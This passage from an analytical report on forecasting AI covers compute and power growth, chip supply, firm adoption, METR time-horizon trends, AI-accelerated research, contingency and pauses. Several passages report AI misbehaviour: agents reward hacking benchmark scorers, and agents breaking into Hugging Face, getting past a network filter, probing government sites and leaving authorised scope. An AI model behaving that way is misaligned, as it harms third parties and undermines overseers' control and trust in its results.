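| Power at a single site | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across a network of US sites | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chip manufacturing | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays inside the computation | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Epoch concluded that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected power to become the limit first and chips second. A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts, several times what the largest aluminium smelters draw. The extrapolation from Grok 4 is eight times larger and lies near the top of the range for networked power, which makes the lower half of the forecast range more believable than the upper half. The extrapolated run is still possible, because Epoch thought a company willing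 to pay for new power stations could go further with three to five years' notice.

Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of growth in training compute from fourfold to fivefold a year. With EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, it later estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. It also found that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018. This source of growth must run out, because a developer who trains for more than a year will miss better chips and methods that arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts observed growth at 4.8-fold a year, compared with 3.2-fold if every run lasted exactly one year. Epoch AI warns that overall growth could therefore slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

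The 2024 analysis mostly did not consider whether companies would want to pay. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still forecasts that growth will continue through 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a change, along with the automation of AI research itself, which could increase growth.

### Buildings, money and chips in late 2026

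The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds it, with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Among the sites with projected dates, the largest due by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. Growing from 1.5 to 3.7 million in the fourteen months from November 2026 would mean doubling about every eleven months, while keeping to the seven-month trend would require a site of about 6 million. The construction under way therefore supports continued growth, but at a slower pace than the observed trend.

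Construction plans are not fully predictable either. In June 2026 Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July, and by early November it put the site at 1.5 million. But a site large enough to keep up the old pace would probably have to be under construction already, because it would take two years to build.

Funding for AI data centers is less secure than the buildings themselves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate from June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Beyond that point, they would need to draw down savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders to fund the growth, and lenders can refuse. AI developers' expenses are growing too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, compared with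 $433 million in the whole of 2023.

Chip supply is still growing fast, though less fast than it was. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was doubling every seven months, but it used data from 2022 onwards, which included the 2023 surge. There are signs of a further slowdown, though Epoch notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In 2024 Epoch identified the main constraints on supply as advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip. In May 2026 it estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If that is right, a backlog of demand should keep the factories busy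 for a while even if new orders weaken.

Training compute is growing twice as fast as new chip capacity. If both rates continued for five years, the largest training run's share of the world's new chips would grow roughly 32-fold. A developer can keep increasing its share while that share is small, but eventually training compute can grow only as fast as new chip capacity.

### Adoption by firms

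Firms' use of AI has grown far more slowly than any of these inputs. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the survey in late 2025 that the employment-weighted share of businesses using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at firms with more than 250 staff. Other surveys from that year also pointed to a stall. Mint cites a tracker by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues, in which 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% did a year later. That is growth of about 4% in a year, compared with 150% a year for new chip capacity, though the tracker counts people rather than firms.

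Measured AI adoption depends greatly on the survey question. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on a survey of about 6,000 companies in four countries, puts the share of American firms using any AI technology at 78%. The executives who responded used AI themselves for an average of about an hour and a half a week. To identify a trend, planners should compare answers to the same question over time rather than combine figures from different surveys.

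Firms can adopt AI without building anything two years in advance, and they can cancel a subscription much more easily than they can abandon a half-built data centre. But adoption passes the test of independent actors better than any other AI trend, because it depends on separate decisions by very many firms. It also affects the faster trends. According to Mint, JPMorgan Chase calculated that technology companies would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify their planned spending to 2030, compared with about $50 billion at the time. Businesses would have to provide most of that revenue. If they adopt AI too slowly, lenders may stop financing the spending long before electricity runs short.

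### Committed, self-reinforcing or merely observed

A trend is *committed* if existing contracts and construction already determine most of its course over the next few years, and *self-reinforcing* if its own results help pay for it to continue. It is *merely observed* if the data fit a line but there is no known reason they will keep doing so. A trend can move from one class to another over time.

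| Trend | Class | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity and power, to early 2028 | Committed | Late grid connections, missing chips, an owner's bankruptcy |
| Data-centre capacity and power, after that | Self-reinforcing | Shortage of new power stations, loss of funding |
| Capital spending | Self-reinforcing | Weak AI revenue, lenders' refusal |
| Chip and memory supply | Partly committed, then self-reinforcing | War over Taiwan, where much advanced chip production takes place; memory shortages |
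| Training compute at fivefold a year | Merely observed | Flat budgets, the limit on run length, a pause by developers |
| Firms' adoption | Merely observed | Costly failures, new liability rules; a much more reliable product could speed it up |

Growth in training compute still depends on developers' choices, although it has been among the steadiest trends in AI and rests partly on data centers that companies have already committed to building. Those data centers make large training runs possible, but their owners can use the same chips to serve customers, and a developer can cancel next year's record run even if every building is finished. Capability trends, which depend partly on training compute, are also difficult to measure.

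## Can trends in AI capability be extrapolated?

People who disagree about extending an AI capability trend often disagree about different things. Some doubt that the curve will keep its shape. Others accept the curve but doubt that the tests behind it measure real ability, or expect the causes of recent growth to run out. Still others expect very capable AI systems but think they will take decades to change society. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, divides the dispute similarly. It adds that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

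### The METR series and the Epoch index

The best-known capability trend is METR's time horizon at 50% success. In January 2026, METR re-estimated it for 14 models on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
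| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake and lowered its recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20%, but the growth continued. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The case for extrapolation is that an exponential curve has fitted these data well for years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though at different levels. The growth continued even as developers shifted from relying mainly on bigger models to relying mainly on training models to reason step by step.

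A second trend is the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into this single score so that it can keep rising after models have mastered any one test. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the recent pace at 14 or 15 points a year. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute got almost the same figure, 4.2 months, directly from METR's 80% horizons.

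This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends are based mostly on tasks that a computer can grade, and the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

### What the starting date does to a projection

METR reports three doubling times for the same series, depending on where the fit begins. If $h_0$ is the present horizon and $D$ the doubling time, the horizon after a time $t$ is

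$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}.$$

The table applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| First year of the fit | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,610 hours |

The two-year projections range from under two weeks of work to about forty, counting forty hours per week, a 23-fold difference. The top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval is only about four times the bottom. An analyst who reports a careful interval for the latest model but picks a starting year without comment therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

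Fitting a trend to a longer record averages out more noise, as Farmer and Lafond's formula shows, but the result is misleading if growth changed permanently in 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR moved to its larger task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

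One year later, the middle row looks best. Naam reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably with 50% success, since Naam's own figures imply roughly nine hours at 80%. But Todd converted the estimate from Anthropic's version of the ECI, so nobody has measured it on tasks of that length.

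### Does the curve keep its shape?

Growth that will later level off can look exponential for years. The usual model is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve:

$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the speed, and $t_0$ is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Long before $t_0$, the formula is nearly the same as $\gamma e^{k(t-t_0)}$, an ordinary exponential. METR rejects the logistic fit because, when all the data come from before $t_0$, tiny changes in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

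Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's older estimates for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve was closer to the data than METR's, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

That comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The S-curve has an extra parameter, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, and they fitted it to minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of minutes, which gives every doubling equal weight. In minutes, the few most recent models dominate the fit, because missing a three-hour horizon by 10% (18 minutes) counts far more than missing a four-minute horizon by half (2 minutes).

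The S-curve also implied a testable limit on time horizons. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The frontier models of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on the older task set, so the curve's ceiling could not be far above 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, exceeded that ceiling. Three months later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon more than three times as long as the ceiling.

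Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially while new curves keep arriving and flattens after the last one. On this view, extending METR's line assumes another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The model's specific projection has already proved too low, because until July 2026 it ran close to METR's seven-month trend, which implied a horizon of six or seven hours by then. That error does not undermine the general point that continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues presented their work as a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

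The data are equally bad at ruling out growth that is faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year the horizon is only about 1.3 times as long as under steady four-month doubling, a difference that would disappear inside METR's intervals. After two years it is more than six times as long. The doubling times add up to

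$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months},$$

so after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. Something would have to break the pattern before then, but the formula cannot show what or when. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, accordingly treat a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible up to 2030.

### Does the measure track real ability?

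METR's series is least reliable for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a skilled person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and frontier models are now in that range.

The human times also come from skilled testers who do not know the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often need much less time.

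Equal ratios on the scale may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

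This probably makes the 89-day doubling time too short for forecasting, because frontier models crossed the easy stretch in 2024. The horizon still grew fast afterward, doubling about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both beyond that stretch. Two models are weak evidence for a rate, but the result is again close to four months.

Scoring is another problem because an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the job, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR looks for these "reward hacks" with language models and keyword searches, and human reviewers decide how to score the flagged runs. Their decisions can change the measured time horizon substantially. If an agent honestly completes half of its attempts at tasks of some length and passes another tenth by cheating, counting the cheating as success raises its success rate from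 50% to 60%. On the time-horizon curve given earlier, with $\beta = 1$, that makes the horizon 1.5 times as long, equivalent to more than two months of growth at the recent pace.

#### Half the time is not often enough

At the higher reliability that employers want, horizons are much shorter. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview four hours at 80% success, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task, its success rate is

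$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

like the decay of a radioactive element. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. The real pattern is less tidy. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the kind of task matters as well as its length.

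METR reports that the trends at 50% and 80% reliability are very similar. If so, models will reach the same task lengths at higher reliability, only later. With horizons doubling every four months, the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about eight months, and Ord's 99% horizon lags it by about two years. METR does not measure the 99% horizon; doing so would require many more tasks.

#### Work inside AI companies

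Naam objects that this similarity does not hold outside the benchmark. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work, he finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks) and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concedes that exponential growth would soon close a gap of that size, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

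OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update on which part of this analysis is based, reports that the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both readings can be right. If we treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's kind of curve to each month's pair of success rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are extrapolated far outside the bands, so their closeness to Naam's figure is partly luck. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, the calculation suggests that agents at OpenAI have improved at long jobs almost as fast as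 the benchmark trend, but have hardly become more dependable at short ones. That kind of progress helps a company that checks every result a lot, but does very little for one that wants to stop checking.

Whether AI succeeds at a task depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR found similar unevenness when it added longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people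 at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely reason is that much of developers' recent progress has come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and is trained to favor those that earn a reward. This works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks also require checkable answers, so they tend to measure the tasks on which AI improves fastest.

### Do the causes persist?

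Reinforcement learning may also explain why growth sped up in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the January estimates, puts growth at roughly tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can grow only about as fast as those budgets do.

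Ord reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for each extra unit of computing power, and that much of the recent gain comes from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers pay for training once, but longer computation adds a cost every time a model runs. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, so his prediction has not yet been tested.

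#### AI research that speeds itself up

The opposite objection is that extrapolation is too cautious, because AI systems now help to build their successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

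Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. One sceptic complained that the assessment "is missing too much". In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. METR also warned that the scores cover easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look like an acceleration.

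There are also other explanations for the acceleration. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to account for much of the acceleration. Results from public models support these explanations, since the best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, only slightly faster than before and far from double the earlier pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and that public models alone are consistent with a single jump. If that is right, public data will lag behind developments inside the companies.

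Even a real doubling of speed does not guarantee that growth will keep accelerating. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, this labour increases the total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second step is the crux, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour helps little if they have to wait for chips. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest views of this bottleneck, but that the bottleneck could still limit progress later. He now considers it much more likely that AI research will be fully automated soon, but only moderately more likely that an explosive acceleration will follow.

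In the terms used earlier for momentum, METR's series has been a merely observed trend. If METR is right about Anthropic, the trend is becoming self-reinforcing, which would give more reason to expect it to continue but less reason to draw it as a straight line.

### Does ability turn into effects?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slow, even if METR's chart is accurate. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption can move only as fast as people, organisations and laws adjust. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They conclude that the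 main economic effects will take decades.

AI researchers make a similar distinction when asked. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that question wording can shift such answers by 10 or 15 years, but that would explain only a small part of the 69-year gap.

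The slow growth in firms' use of AI fits this argument. The argument is weakest for the AI industry, where the people who build agents also use them, need nobody's permission and adopt new ones within weeks. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. If AI research speeds up before the rest of the economy has adapted, slow adoption elsewhere would not directly slow the growth in capability, but it could do so indirectly by discouraging investors.

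### How the predictions have done

Predictions of an early plateau have the worst record. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. A year later GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes, and within four years of the essay Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. Marcus's claim was narrower than his title. He argued that making neural networks larger would not by itself give them reliable reasoning, and he can fairly say that later gains owed much to reasoning training and software tools. He still disputes that the newest systems amount to AGI. But anyone who planned for a halt in 2022 was wrong, as were those who, Ge and colleagues recall, thought capabilities were levelling off just before reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

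Experts who expected AI progress to continue have often underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours. About a month later, METR measured around 12 hours, with ten months left in the year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated a factor of roughly 2 for progress at Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

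These errors concern benchmarks and research speed, and most come from people who follow AI closely enough to publish forecasts and admit mistakes. They do not show that forecasts about jobs or economic growth are also too low.

Extrapolations have overshot too. The 89-day doubling time implied a horizon of 93 hours by November 2026, more than twice Todd's estimate. In the 2025 scenario AI 2027, AI systems can by now complete software tasks several months long. Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% success by a factor of more than 100. However, thezvi reads the speed-up of research at Anthropic as several months ahead of the same scenario.

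## Which parts of AI's future depend on decisions and accidents?

An outcome is contingent if a different decision by a few people, or a single event, would make a lasting change to it. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when, in November 1978, the government asked voters whether to switch it on. The no side won with 50.5% of the vote, so about 15,000 people changing their minds would have reversed the result. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the reactor has never run. The owners had already spent the money, which is the kind of momentum that gets data centres finished, but that didn't determine whether the station would be used.

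### Tests of contingency

Political scientists use the term *critical juncture* for a brief period in which large change is possible. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, stress that choices made in such a period last because they close off the alternatives. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* defines a critical event as one that is both contingent and causally important for the outcome in a particular case. The monsoon rain in Wack's example causes the flood, but it isn't contingent, because nobody at Benares can decide whether it falls. A coin toss over who speaks first in a debate is contingent, but it rarely affects the outcome.

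The hardest thing to establish is whether an outcome would have happened anyway. *Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) explains how the philosopher William MacAskill separates this question from how much a change matters and how long it lasts. Suppose a government bans unsupervised AI agents from hospitals for twenty years. If doctors would have kept them out for eighteen of those years without a ban, the ban accounts for only two. A decision that only hastens or delays an outcome changes the path only if something else happens in the meantime, such as a safety discovery or a war.

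Contingency does not mean randomness. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* treats the question of whether history could have gone differently as almost independent of whether the world is deterministic. A pencil balanced on its point obeys deterministic laws, yet a breath decides which way it falls. A casino's yearly profit is close to certain although every spin of the wheel is random. (The word has other meanings too; *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* counts eight.)

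Often only part of an outcome is contingent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same width replace more than twenty others. These events left each country with a track width that was very expensive to change, but they didn't decide whether it would have railways. Hughes saw that power systems were open at first and later became self-preserving, and *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) finds the same pattern in other large social structures. Jedlička suggests that early choices about AI, such as whether developers publish their models or keep them behind a paid service, could have similarly lasting effects.

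### Does competition make the main path inevitable?

The argument for inevitability can rest on competition alone. Even if every developer would prefer that all of them slow down, one that slows alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals, who build the system anyway. Replacing a chief executive changes little, because the successor faces the same pressure. Restraint has to be nearly unanimous to work, which gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of honouring a pause, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

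In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a 2025 workshop with Canadian security officials, Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the number of leading developers and the gap between them as one of their three main uncertainties. They think policy decisions could help bring AI progress to a plateau and a global cyber event could conceivably stall it, though they consider a stall unlikely.

Belief in inevitability also affects what lawmakers attempt. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses frequently presented AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." To a legislator who accepts this view, the question of whether to permit the technology seems settled, and the remaining decisions are about how to adapt to it.

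The best reply is that people also decide the incentives. Take two states that have agreed to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If one breaks the agreement, it gains an advantage worth $W$ but runs a probability $q$ of losing control of the system, at a cost $C$. It does better to keep the agreement when

$$qC > W.$$

With $q$ at 10% and $W$ at 100, the state keeps the pause only if it puts the harm from losing control at more than 1,000. A treaty that shared the benefits and halved $W$ would lower that threshold to 500. This simplified calculation leaves out the fear that the other side is cheating, which can make a state race when it would rather not. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a fuller model and also finds that a smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. It finds too that certainty about whether superintelligence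 can be built encourages racing, while moderate doubt widens the range of cases in which a pause is rational. Company leaders who tell governments that superintelligence is certainly coming may therefore be encouraging them to race.

The main question is whether anyone can change the incentives quickly enough and check that others comply. Competition is a good reason to expect somebody to keep building more capable systems, but it is a much weaker guide to who may use them, who pays when they fail, or which jobs still require a person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. An undecided planner can make "nobody deliberately slows progress" a separate condition in a forecast, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) did, or use it as a yes-or-no driver in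 a set of scenarios.

### Technologies that people stopped or redirected

In 1971 the US Senate voted 51 to 46 against further money for Boeing's supersonic airliner, and the project ended. Two years later, the US aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British and French airlines bought it, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. The close Senate vote had lasting effects, but Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that an American rival might have failed anyway, a few years later and at greater expense.

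Nuclear power is stronger evidence, because countries with access to the same technology chose differently. France began a large building programme in 1974 and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while neighbouring Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite the American rejection of nuclear energy after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a warning of what a serious AI failure could do. But American utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years because costs were rising and demand for electricity was lower than they had expected, so the accident was not the only cause.

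Human cloning is the closest example of a technology being completely halted. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many governments banned reproductive cloning within a few years, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human exists. Technical difficulty is probably not the only obstacle, because Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method.

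Sceptics object that AI offers far larger returns than supersonic flight, nuclear power or human cloning. Concorde had few customers, power companies could burn coal or gas instead of building reactors, and hardly anybody wants a clone. AI companies expect to sell to nearly every business, and governments want the same systems for their armies. Sceptics add that anyone looking for examples of restraint will tend to pick cases where restraint was easy. This last point seems right, so the three cases cannot show that people would give up something as profitable as AI.

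The other part of the objection, that AI has too many developers, is only half right. Many groups can copy or adapt an existing model, but few can afford the largest training runs, which need huge sites and chips that come mostly from one designer. Governments could therefore restrain these runs more easily than the use of models that are already public, though they may not want to. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reviews the precedents other writers have used for AI, including the space race, in vitro fertilisation and atomic energy, and finds a recurring mismatch between having the leverage to govern a technology and having an interest in doing so.

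### Pauses and promises in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. An accident and a decision by a few executives had delayed the company's work by some weeks.

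The second pause was broader and had no fixed end. OpenAI said in September that it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

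These decisions could change the path if they lead OpenAI to train its models differently, or if other developers adopt the same standard for release. If OpenAI only adds some filters, or a rival releases an equivalent model first, the decisions will have changed only the timing. OpenAI's researchers still used agents much more in October than in September, so the company did not become less dependent on them. This is an early sign that only the timing will change.

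Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its safety policy in February and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence for the inevitability side, because a company that had promised to pause even if others did not concluded that it should not. So far the decision has had no effect on AI's path or timing that is visible to outsiders. It removed a possible pause that might have changed the path, and the effect would appear only if Anthropic built a model that the old policy would have stopped.

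On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. None of these measures has to delay a training run. The accord could still change how AI develops if outside audits became routine and later laws relied on them, or if legislators treated it as a reason not to pass laws. For now it fails the test of persistence, since any signatory can withdraw.

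### What happens in Intelligence Rising

Nobody can replay real decisions about AI with different people in charge, so role-playing games serve as a substitute. Avin surveyed ways to explore AI futures and singled out role-play as promising, which led to the development of *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

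Players divide into four teams, two playing the governments of the United States and China and two playing technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind, from a treaty to a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and they may keep their choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results, often with dice, and updates each team's budget and military, diplomatic and cyber power.

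In the game, research can eventually lead to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. Often several teams deploy one on the last turn. Each team rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to make the ending a bad one.

The companies raced each other in almost every game where research was public. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Blockades of Taiwan's chip exports slowed AI but did not stop it. In only a few games did teams agree to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

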